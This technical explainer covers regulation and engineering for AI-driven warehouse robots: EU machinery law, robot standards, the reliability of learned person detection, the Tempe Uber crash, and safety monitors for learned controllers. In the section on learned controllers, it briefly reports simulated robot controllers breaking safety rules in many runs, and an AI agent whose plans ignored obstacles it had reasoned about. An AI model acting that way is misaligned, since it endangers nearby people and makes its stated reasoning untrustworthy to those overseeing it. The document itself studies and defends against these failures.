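The notified body can examine a sample of the design, audit the manufacturer's whole quality system or inspect each unit. Examining a sample is likely to suit a maker of identical warehouse robots, while inspecting each unit makes more sense for a one-off robot. If the learned system is built into a robot, the compulsory check covers only the learned system, so a notified body's certificate for the person detector does not show that anyone independent has checked the brakes.

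The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers a detector that was trained once and then frozen. A narrow reading would cover only components that keep learning after delivery. Some of the wording supports this, including a reference to the machine's "learning phase" and the duty to foresee how its behaviour will evolve. A broader reading would cover any safety function whose behaviour came from training. The rule's purpose supports the broader reading, since a frozen detector can miss a kneeling picker just as easily as one that is still learning.

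The expert group is preparing a guide to the Regulation, and one of its drafting subgroups deals with AI. The guide will not be binding, so a court could reach a different conclusion. Until the question is settled, the cautious course is to involve a notified body whenever a trained component performs a safety function. A manufacturer can also avoid the question through design. If a conventional laser scanner triggers the protective stop and the learned detector only helps plan smoother routes, the detector isn't performing the safety function.

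### The dispute over machinery and the AI Act

The AI Act, passed in 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including certain safety components of products. Machinery was among the products these requirements were due to cover directly until *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed it. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, record keeping and incident reporting.

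The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records that the Council adopted the act making this change on 29 June 2026. Parliament had held its final vote on 16 June, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, reports as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May, but that is before Parliament's vote and may be a slip for 29 June. The act is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

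The case for the change is that two laws could otherwise govern the same component. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. After the change, its manufacturer should not have to assess the vision system under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. A single set of requirements could also help a small robot maker, which may not have separate staff for AI law and machine safety.

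Ståhl and Romani (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation oppose the change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine an AI braking system on a forklift that fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate work, and that replacing known rules with rules still to be written creates an avoidable risk. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani reply that a standard cannot create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

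The act itself gives the unions good support on duplication. Its preamble describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", and lists provisions that let companies combine the paperwork. A few paragraphs later, the European Union justifies the machinery change by saying the two laws "might lead to overlaps". Under the AI Act, makers of products under its direct regime must also include its requirements in the assessment they already carry out under product law. A second full assessment was therefore not inevitable, although having to follow two legal texts is itself a burden.

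The claim that workers have lost protection in the meantime is weaker. The same act postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all products of this kind until 2 August 2028, so no one has lost a protection that was already in force. Ståhl and Romani are also not quite right that the Machinery Regulation has no comparable obligations specific to AI, since it will require a record of safety-related decisions and, for self-evolving safety functions, an outside assessment. But it lacks detailed rules on training data, which would be the most relevant ones for a detector trained only on people standing and walking.

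The loss of employers' duties could last longer. The AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties, such as informing workers before using such a system in the workplace. These duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission does not have to carry them over. The Machinery Regulation mainly covers companies that make and sell machines, so any replacement would have to come from employment law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the act, describes the protection as "relocated", which is more accurate for manufacturers' duties than for employers' duties.

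Manufacturers also have little guidance for the period before 2028. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 only one of the AI Act's harmonised standards had been published, with the rest still in development. That standard covers quality management and does not specify, for example, how many images of kneeling people a detector needs.

### Robot standards and their status

ISO has thoroughly revised its industrial robot standard and is writing a new one for robots that fall over if their motors stop working.

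| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, then their applications and work cells | Published 2025; harmonised under the old EU Directive since 7 September 2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; the revision widens this to service robots | Edition of 2014; the EU's September 2026 update added no newer one |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, for the US | Part 1 (2020) for manufacturers, part 2 (2023) for integrators; part 3 is meant for users |
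| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Unfinished |

According to IBF Solutions, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d and "category 3", a design in which no single fault disables the safety function, for safety-related control functions in general. The 2025 edition largely drops this blanket rule and sets requirements function by function. A buyer should therefore ask for the performance level of each safety function and compare it with the standard, because level d for every function is no longer enough to show compliance.

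R15.08, from the American robotics association A3, covers robots that fall between the standards for robot arms and those for driverless vehicles. It treats a mobile base with an arm as a distinct type. This is useful for the warehouse robot, whose arm can swing into an aisle while the base is moving. Separate assessments of the arm and the base could miss that hazard.

ISO 13482 was written for robots that serve, carry or physically assist people, so it assumes closer contact with untrained users than ISO 10218 does. Its revision should suit commercial service robots better, but it is still a draft, so manufacturers cannot use it to claim the legal presumption of conformity. The same is true of ISO 25785-1. Manufacturers can use its drafts to identify hazards to analyse, but not yet as a benchmark for certification.

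### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE mark for machinery, and OSHA, its federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots. Employers must follow general rules, such as those on machine guarding and lockout, and have a broader duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm.

To prove a breach of that broader duty, OSHA must show, among other things, that the hazard was recognised and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. Voluntary standards can help prove both. If R15.08 describes a hazard and a remedy, a warehouse that ignored them will find it harder to argue that nobody could have known. Manufacturers also face lawsuits after an accident, as Litton did over Robert Williams's death.

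The American system can adapt quickly, because a new standard can influence what counts as a recognised hazard without a new law. But much of the scrutiny comes after someone has complained or been hurt, so a deployer who wants an independent check before the robots arrive usually has to ask for it in the contract.

China marks mandatory national standards GB and recommended ones GB/T, although a law or contract can make a recommended standard binding. The GB/T 48317 series, which is recommended, takes effect on 1 April 2027. China also plans to have 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028. These will help manufacturers only if they agree with one another and with ISO's standards. Otherwise, a company selling in both China and Europe will have to test the same robot twice.

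### Spotting a wrong classification

A reviewer can start with the declaration of conformity. For a robot first supplied in the EU after 20 January 2027, the declaration should name the Machinery Regulation, not the Machinery Directive. It should also give the year of each standard it relies on, and the reviewer should check the current EU list for that edition and any restriction on it.

The CE mark also shows whether a notified body took part in the assessment, because the body's identification number follows the mark if it did. If a robot relies on a learned component to stop for people but has no such number, the absence needs a written explanation. One possible explanation is that the component is frozen after training, though this depends on a narrow reading of "self-evolving". Saying that the robot is "CE certified" doesn't explain the missing number, because most manufacturers apply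 the mark on their own authority.

Other warning signs are easier to spot. A certificate of conformity with ISO 25785-1 cannot be genuine while the standard is unfinished. A certificate for the arm alone does not cover the moving base, the fleet software or the site. A classification that describes the robot's body but not who will be near it is incomplete, because which laws and standards apply depends largely on who those people are.

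### Two robots in one warehouse

Suppose the warehouse is in the EU and the deployer buys a walking humanoid in February 2027 to carry cartons alongside newly delivered wheeled robots. Only employees will be near the robots.

| Question | Wheeled robot with an arm | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Machinery Regulation apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Which robot standards fit? | ISO 10218 for the arm and its application, plus the standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, for the base | ISO 10218 for some of the hazards of its arms; ISO 25785-1 for balance, once it exists |
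| Is a notified body compulsory? | Yes, if a self-evolving learned component performs a safety function; otherwise no | The same test, applied to balance as well as to the detection of people |

The humanoid's shape doesn't put it in a separate legal category. The Regulation still applies if the maker ships it without the software for carrying cartons, because a machine that lacks only the software for an application its manufacturer foresaw counts as machinery.

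Balance is harder to classify. Under the Regulation, a safety function has to serve a protective measure. If the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on the balance controller to keep the robot from falling on a picker, the controller is a protective measure, even though the manufacturer might argue that it merely lets the robot walk. If that controller uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour, a notified body has to assess it. The classification also affects how the rules due in 2028 apply, because the AI Act's definition of a high-risk safety component depends partly on whether the product needs an outside assessment.

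If the controller isn't in that category, the manufacturer can do its own assessment of the humanoid, even though no finished standard deals specifically with how such a machine should fall. The law still requires the manufacturer to control the risk of a fall, but the deployer has no agreed benchmark for judging whether it has done so. Before accepting the humanoid, the deployer should ask for the manufacturer's analysis of a fall at full load, including the area the robot could land on. If the manufacturer can't provide one, the humanoid should work behind a fence, at least as far from the people on the other side as it could reach in a fall.

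## Making the detection of people reliable enough

The warehouse robot can stop for a kneeling picker only if one of its sensors detects the picker while there is still room to brake. Robots detect people in two main ways. Safety-rated sensors, such as laser scanners, respond to any object inside a set zone. Learned vision uses a learned component to recognise people in camera images. A scanner stops the robot for a cardboard box as readily as for a person, while learned vision can tell them apart but sometimes makes mistakes.

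### Laser scanners

A safety laser scanner measures distance by timing how long infrared pulses take to reflect back. A pulse reflected from a shelf 3 m away returns after 20 billionths of a second. A rotating mirror spreads the pulses across a flat, fan-shaped area. SICK's 2016 manual, *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner*, describes a model that covers up to 275° and can detect objects as small as 30 mm. If anything enters the protective field, the scanner switches a pair of safety outputs, and the robot's controls must then stop the robot.

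IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the standard for these scanners, covers the detection of objects in a zone, but not complex classification of objects or outdoor use. Because the scanner doesn't have to recognise anything, engineers can test it with simple objects of known size and reflectivity. According to SICK's glossary entry *AOPDDR*, even the weak reflection from dark clothing is enough to detect a person.

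The main gap in detection arises because a scanner covers only a flat area. A scanner mounted 20 cm above the floor detects the legs of a standing or kneeling picker, but it misses an arm reaching out from behind a shelf at chest height. Integrators can cover more of the space with extra scanners or three-dimensional sensors. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reports on a three-dimensional sensor that uses sound.

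People also set scanners up badly. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015) found that users often ignored the manufacturer's instruction to enlarge the zone to allow for measuring error. The warehouse robot needs 60 cm to stop from top speed. If its scanner has a measuring error of 10 cm, a 60 cm zone is 10 cm too short, even before allowing for the picker's movement.

### Learned vision

Stopping for every object can make a robot almost useless. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm in a factory where driverless vehicles deliver goods. A scanner would stop the arm whenever a vehicle came near. They don't consider a collision between the arm and a vehicle a safety hazard, so their learned detector is meant to stop the arm only for people. The dangerous error is to classify a person as a vehicle,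 because the arm then keeps moving.

| Situation | Laser scanner | Learned vision |
|---|---|---|
| Picker kneeling in the aisle | Detects them if part of the body crosses the scanned plane | May miss them if the training images lacked kneeling people |
| Arm reaching in above the scanned plane | Misses it | Can detect it if it is in view |
| Power cut | Still works, because it supplies its own light | May miss everyone |
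| Glass door | Misses it | May miss it |
| Trolley left in the aisle | Stops for it | Can steer around it, or mistake it for a person |
| Picker hidden behind a rack | Misses them | Misses them |

A learned vision system has no single failure rate, because how often it misses people depends on who is in front of it. Suppose a detector misses one standing warehouse picker in a million and one kneeling picker in 1,000. If 1% of the people it encounters are kneeling, it misses about 1 person in 91,000. If a manager fills the bottom shelves for Christmas and the share of kneeling pickers rises to 10%, it misses about 1 in 9,900, which is about nine times as often, even though its hardware and software haven't changed.

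### How many people may the robot miss?

Suppose each robot encounters a person 20 times an hour, and the deployer will accept at most one dangerous miss per million hours. The robot may then miss at most one person in 20 million encounters, which for the whole fleet is about one miss every ten years. The hazard analysis assumed a detector that misses one kneeling picker in 100,000. With that detector, misses of kneeling pickers alone would be about six times the limit.

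A miss here means an entire encounter in which the robot doesn't detect the person in time to stop. Suppliers may instead quote a miss rate per image, which can't easily be converted to a rate per encounter. A camera that takes ten images a second has many chances to detect a picker, but a picker whose dark coat blends into the background in one image will probably blend into the next one too.

A single detector is unlikely to meet the limit of 1 miss in 20 million encounters, so designers may combine two. If each misses 1 person in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million encounters (10,000 × 10,000), which is five times better than the limit.

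Adding a second detector helps only if the robot stops when either one detects a person. If the software waits for both to agree, a miss by either one is enough to cause a collision, and the combined miss rate is about 1 in 5,000. Designers may still be tempted to require agreement because it reduces false stops. At one false stop per robot per hour, the fleet would make 100,000 a year, and staff would soon look for a way to switch the detectors off.

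### Misses with a shared cause

The figure of 1 in 100 million is correct only if the two detectors miss people for unrelated reasons. If 1% of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both, that cause alone makes both detectors miss the same person once in a million encounters (1% of 1 in 10,000). This is 20 times the limit, or about two dangerous misses a year across the fleet.

| Each detector misses | Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss | Dangerous misses per million hours |
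|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 in 100 million | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | About 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | About 1 in 10 million | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | About 1 in 20 million | 1 |

The third row shows that the pair would still miss twice as many people as allowed even if each detector were ten times better. The original detectors would meet the limit only if no more than about one miss in 2,500 had a shared cause. So once two detectors are reasonably good, removing shared causes can help more than improving either one.

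Some shared causes of failure are easy to find. Two cameras may use the same power supply, or two learned detectors may have learned from the same images. A coat hung on the robot can cover both a scanner and a camera. A picker who steps out from behind a rack is hidden from almost any sensor on the robot until the last moment, so adding sensors to the robot won't help, but placing one at the end of the aisle or lowering the robot's speed near corners could help.

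Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* describes a "Safety Net" that detects whole objects and body parts and also analyzes depth and motion. These methods may well miss different people. But if they all rely on the same cameras, a power cut that turns off the lights could disable all of them. Pairing a camera with a laser scanner avoids this problem, because the scanner does not need room lighting.

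The 1% is an assumption, and a manufacturer should replace it with a measurement. Engineers can run both detectors on the same recorded encounters and count the people both miss. In a million encounters, each detector would miss about 100 people. If their misses were independent, the chance that both would miss the same person even once would be about 1 in 100, so a single such miss is good reason to doubt that they are independent.

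### Specifying the data and the pass mark

Developers use learned vision partly because nobody can write an exact definition of what a person looks like. For this reason, Kurzidem and colleagues treat the training data as the specification. If the data contain no kneeling people, the specification leaves them out, even if the operating domain includes them.

Developers should therefore turn each entry in the operating domain into a requirement for images. Kurzidem and colleagues' domain includes lighting, airborne particles, shadows and objects that people carry. Each entry has limits and assumptions, such as that people walk at no more than 1.6 m/s and move their arms and legs at no more than 2 m/s. A picker who runs exceeds those limits, so either the site has to prevent running or the developers have to extend the entry.

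For the warehouse, the specification might list five postures, four degrees of concealment, three light levels and three types of clothing, which make 180 combinations. Counting the images for each combination would reveal gaps that a total of two million images could hide.

The test data should show different people from the training data, recorded on different days and preferably in different aisles. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if developers split one recording at random into training and test images, they test the detector on near copies of its training images. The labels also matter, because the test will count a miss as correct if the labellers overlooked the same half-hidden picker.

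Two thresholds then need to be set. One is the score at which the software treats an object as a person. Lowering it reduces misses but causes more false stops. The other is the pass mark, the highest miss rate the deployer will accept. The pass mark should apply separately to each important group, such as kneeling pickers, because the average miss rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is dangerously high.

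Kurzidem and colleagues argue that developers can't derive definite performance requirements for a learned model at the start. They recommend repeating a cycle of setting requirements, collecting data, choosing a model, measuring it and correcting its weaknesses until there is enough evidence that it is safe. If the model can't meet a requirement, the developers renegotiate it with the other parties. This is a realistic way to develop a detector, but it makes it easy to lower the requirement to whatever the detector has achieved.

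One remedy is to keep a final set of test data away from the developers and decide the pass mark before the test. The limit of 1 miss in 20 million for the whole robot should not change. If the learned detector misses more often than its share of that limit allows, the robot needs a second detector or a lower speed to stay within the limit.

### Noticing unfamiliar input

A learned detector can report high confidence about something that was not in its training data. Suppose developers trained it to label objects as people, pallets or trolleys, and a technician walks past in a bulky silver freezer suit. The software must divide its probability among those three labels, so it may report "pallet, 95%". The score measures how well a label fits compared with the other two, so it can be high even when none of them fits well.

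A light meter can detect that the aisle is too dark, but not that a person looks unlike those in the training images. For that, developers can compare the network's internal response to a new image with its responses to the training images, or run several separately trained networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The robot could then slow down and call the supervisor.

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) tested a limited version of this idea in their bachelor thesis, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*. They built a neural network to control access to a hazardous area by classifying people in camera images as authorised, unauthorised or unknown. They developed three versions, trained on a small group of people in an unchanging setting, and compared several ways of preparing the images, including greyscale and cropping. The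 best accuracy was 97%.

This is far from what a safety function needs. An accuracy of 97% means three wrong answers in 100, and it counts letting an unauthorised person into the area, which is dangerous, the same as turning away an authorised worker, which is only a nuisance. Even if only one error in 1,000 were dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors would be 600 times the warehouse's limit. The students also did not test the network outside its planned conditions, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work in new lighting or with unfamiliar clothing.

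A check for unfamiliar input can also fail at the same time as the detector it backs up. If a crouching picker under a grey blanket looks like ordinary stock, the detector finds no person and the check finds nothing unusual. Designers should therefore measure how often both fail together before counting the check as a second, independent detector.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software logged no sensor or system failures during the trip, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

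| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
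| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would usually follow their lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, which shows that even a large number of trips can reveal little about a rare situation.

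The software finally recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the software did not warn her when the delay began, and she was looking down until about a second before impact.

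After the delay, the software still didn't brake hard. Uber had limited its braking to 7 m/s² and had designed it to use maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. The actual speed would have been higher, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber had also limited how quickly they could do so.

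The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, a second detector that might have saved the woman, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

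According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. It also removed the braking delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms at its new test speeds of up to 25 mph, which suggests the delay was unnecessary at those speeds.

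The warehouse robot could have the same faults. If its software classifies a picker pushing a trolley first as a trolley and then as an unknown object, it should still keep one continuous record of the picker's movement. A one-second braking delay would also be dangerous, because at top speed the robot would travel 1.2 m, twice its normal stopping distance, before it began to brake.

### What current guidance accepts

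The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It covers using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions. It therefore doesn't rule out a person detector based on machine learning. But as the testing company Nemko points out, the report sets no mandatory requirements, so a manufacturer can't prove that a detector is safe enough by citing it.

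A more detailed specification, TS 22440, is in preparation. Its third part, which gives examples of how to apply it, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Kurzidem and colleagues say that existing machinery standards apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software but contain little advice on which models, error-reduction methods or measurements to use. They take much of their method from ISO/PAS 8800, which was written for road vehicles.

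For now, the easiest design to justify uses a safety-rated scanner to trigger the protective stop and never allows learned vision to cancel it, even though the robot will still stop for boxes and trolleys. If the learned detector can cancel stops, the manufacturer has to make its own case that the detector is reliable enough, and in the EU may also need a notified body to assess it.

A reviewer of such a case should ask for the miss rate per encounter, broken down by posture and concealment, and for the number of people that both detectors missed. An accuracy figure such as "99.9%" provides neither. The reviewer should also ask how long the software waits between detecting a person and braking, and who chose that delay.

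A short trial can reveal faults that don't appear in the paperwork. With the robot's wheels locked, someone can walk past it pushing a trolley, kneel, and stand up holding a large carton in front of their body. The robot's log should show one person moving along one continuous path. If it shows a trolley, a box and an unknown object, each with no history, the software has the same weakness as the software in the Tempe car.

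## Keeping learned controllers within safe limits

A robot that detects every picker can still drive into one if the software that chooses its movements responds badly, and more of that software is now learned. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the torn carton on the returns shelf", and turns them into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model of this kind that controls a humanoid robot's whole body. Developers can adapt a smaller version to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. That may be enough to teach the robot a task, but developers can learn little from so few examples about what it will do when someone leans across the table where it is working.

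### Why nobody can check every case

In a conventional controller, an engineer can find and check the line of code that stops the robot at 1 m. A learned controller has no such line, because its behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers that training has adjusted together. Engineers can't test it on every input either. Even for tiny greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images is over 24,000 digits long.

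Testing a controller by running it and counting safe hours is also slow. To show with 95% confidence that it acts dangerously less than once in a million hours, engineers need about three million hours without a dangerous act. The warehouse's 20 robots would take 30 years to log those hours. The count would have to restart whenever the model was retrained, because retraining can change its behaviour in any situation.

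A buyer can't infer that a learned controller is safe from its task success rate. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated robot runs against safety rules. Controllers that succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of runs. In another group of simulated tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. For example, a robot might put a coffee pot on the right burner but hit something on the way. These rates come from simulations, so they don't predict accidents in a warehouse.

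Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to ensure that its plans are safe. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an AI agent that reasoned explicitly about obstacles and then produced plans that ignored them.

### The monitor and the fallback

A safety monitor makes the problem smaller. Engineers no longer have to show that the learned controller never gives a dangerous command. They have to show that a much simpler program catches dangerous commands in time, and that the robot then does something safe. In the warehouse robot, the arrangement works like this:

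1. The main controller, which may be learned, proposes a command, such as "drive forward at 1.2 m/s".
2. The monitor compares the command with the distance from the laser scanner.
3. A switching rule determines whether that command reaches the motors.
4. If it doesn't, a fallback controller takes over and brings the robot to a safe state, here by braking in a straight line.

The switching rule is the easiest part to get wrong, because it has to trigger the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. If a robot needs 60 cm to stop and its scanner can be off by 10 cm, the fallback has to take over at least 70 cm from a shelf. At 55 cm, a collision is already unavoidable, even though the robot hasn't touched anything.

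The robot needs a separate rule for returning control to the main controller. If the main controller regains control as soon as the distance exceeds 70 cm, it may immediately drive forward again, and the robot will lurch back and forth along the aisle. A stricter condition, such as at least one metre of clearance for two seconds, prevents this.

The quality of the main controller still matters. Suppose the monitor fails to act in one of every 10,000 emergencies. If each robot needs the monitor ten times a day, the fleet has about 62,000 emergencies a year, and the monitor fails in about six of them. With a better main controller that needed the monitor only once a day per robot, it would fail about once every 19 months.

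Legged robots need a more complicated fallback, because cutting the power makes them fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that moves small cubes between two points on a conveyor. A light curtain guards the one open side of its workspace. To stop the robot, a safety-rated controller sends it a message instead of cutting its power. The robot can then stay upright, but the stop works only if the robot's own software can act on the message.

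A larger Unitree humanoid, the H1, lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. According to Yang and colleagues, reports attributed the accident to a malfunction during operation. That description is too vague to tell whether a monitor would have prevented the accident. A monitor might have caught a bad software command, but it would have been little help against a broken motor.

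### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A monitor that can only allow a command or brake hard makes the robot move jerkily. A control barrier function is gentler because it reduces a dangerous command just enough to make it safe.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 m from a person who is standing still at distance *d*. The margin, *h*, is the distance the robot has left to use up:

*h* = *d* − 1

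The robot obeys the rule as long as *h* is zero or more. To keep it there, the designer requires that the margin never shrink faster than a fixed multiple, α, of its current size:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

If the robot approaches at speed *v*, the margin shrinks by *v* metres every second, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*. Substituting this gives −*v* ≥ −α(*d* − 1), which is the same as:

*v* ≤ α(*d* − 1)

With α = 1 per second and a distance of 1.5 m, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. The limit falls as the robot gets closer.

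| Distance to the person | Highest approach speed (α = 1 per second) |
|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m/s, so the robot's own top speed of 1.2 m/s applies |
| 2.2 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0 |
| 0.9 m | −0.1 m/s, so the robot must back away |

Even a robot that always drives at the limit never reaches the 1 m line, because its margin shrinks as *h*(*t*) = *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which always stays above zero. If the robot starts at 1.5 m, its 50 cm margin falls to 18 cm after one second, 7 cm after two and 2.5 cm after three.

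This result holds whether the command comes from a learned model, a programmed route or a person with a joystick, because the filter lets through any command below the limit and lowers any command above it. For a robot arm, the same kind of inequality restricts combinations of joint speeds, and the software looks for the permitted command closest to the one it received.

Some jobs require a robot to touch something dangerous. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) presents a filter for a humanoid that a person steers through a virtual-reality headset. The robot's task is to operate one of two neighbouring electrical switches. A rule that kept its hand away from every switch would make this impossible, so the filter takes account of which switch is the target. The filter relies on a colour and depth camera on the robot, so its protection depends on what that camera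 can detect.

### Brakes, delay and measuring error

The calculation above assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, that its distance reading is exact and up to date, and that the person stands still. None of these assumptions holds for real robots and people.

To follow the falling speed limit, the robot has to slow down at a rate of α × *v*. At 1.2 m/s with α = 1, that is 1.2 m/s², well within the 2 m/s² its brakes can manage. At that speed, the brakes are strong enough as long as α is no more than about 1.7. A designer who wants a faster robot might choose α = 4, which lets it drive at full speed until it is 1.3 m from the person. It then needs 36 cm to brake, so even if the brakes act instantly, it stops at 94 cm, which is 6 cm too close. If a wet floor halves the braking force, α can be no more than about 0.8.

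Delay makes the distance reading too long. A robot driving at 0.5 m/s covers 10 cm in its 0.2 s reaction time, so when the scanner reads 1.5 m, the actual distance may be 1.4 m by the time the robot reacts. With a scanner error of 10 cm, it could be 1.3 m, where the speed limit is 0.3 m/s instead of 0.5. The usual remedy is to subtract the worst-case scanner error and the distance travelled during the worst-case delay from every reading before applying the formula, which makes the robot slower but preserves the guarantee.

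A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s is a bigger problem, because they cover another 32 cm in those 0.2 s, which brings the true distance down to 98 cm. The robot should already be backing away, and it would have to do so at walking pace to keep the full metre, but there may be a shelf or another picker behind it. A designer therefore can't guarantee that people will always be at least a metre from the robot. The designer can more realistically promise that the robot will not drive within a metre of a person, and that it will have stopped before a person reaches it.

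These corrections work only if the robot has detected the person. If the sensors miss a kneeling picker, the formula has no value for *d* and sets no limit.

### What the Safe-ROS team proved

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. They mathematically verified parts of the monitor. The robot ran on the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software for connecting a robot's programs. The robot's ordinary navigation software estimated its position and planned its route using methods that are sometimes wrong.

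The team chose one requirement from an earlier hazard analysis: the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A tiny monitor enforces this. One program checks the shortest laser reading, and if it is below 5 cm, a second program with a single instruction sends a stop signal. A third program, between the navigation software and the motors, normally passes on speed commands unchanged but sets them all to zero after a stop signal.

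The proofs cover the decisions in this chain, but not the whole robot.

| What the team proved | What remains unproved |
|---|---|
| Whenever the monitor's record contains "too close", it will eventually contain "stopped" | That the robot stops immediately, or within any set time |
| After a stop signal, only commands of zero speed go out | That the wheels obey them |
| Without a stop signal, commands pass through unchanged | That the laser detects every obstacle |

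"Eventually" replaced "immediately" because the proof tool couldn't express exact times. The monitor adds "stopped" to its own record right after sending the stop signal, so the first proof would still hold if the brakes had failed. The second and third proofs cover a simplified model of the program that passes on speed commands, but the robot runs a version written in another programming language.

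Tests covered some of what the proofs left out. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The monitor intervened so often that the team adjusted the route planner to keep the robot out of unsafe areas, but the monitor still intervened several times. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, the researchers moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold.

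The prototype has weaknesses that would have to be fixed in a real installation. The monitor and the navigation software shared a computer and a laser, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues say that the two should eventually have separate processors and sensors. They also warn that a stopped robot isn't always safe, for example if it stops near something hazardous. The monitor blocks every speed command, including one to reverse away from a wall that is too close.

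A 5 cm threshold would be far too short for the warehouse robot. Given its reaction time and brakes, the robot can stop within 5 cm only at 0.2 m/s or less, and its top speed is 1.2 m/s. The proofs would still apply at top speed, even though the robot would hit the obstacle.

### Harm at a safe distance

A household robot told to clear the stove might put a hot pan on a child's bed while moving slowly, gripping gently and staying well away from everyone. No rule about speed, force or distance would stop it, because the danger is that a hot pan can burn bedding and skin.

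A warehouse robot might create a less obvious hazard by storing drain cleaner above baby food or setting a carton of batteries beside a heater. Researchers call the ability to avoid such hazards semantic safety, because it depends on what objects are and what people use them for.

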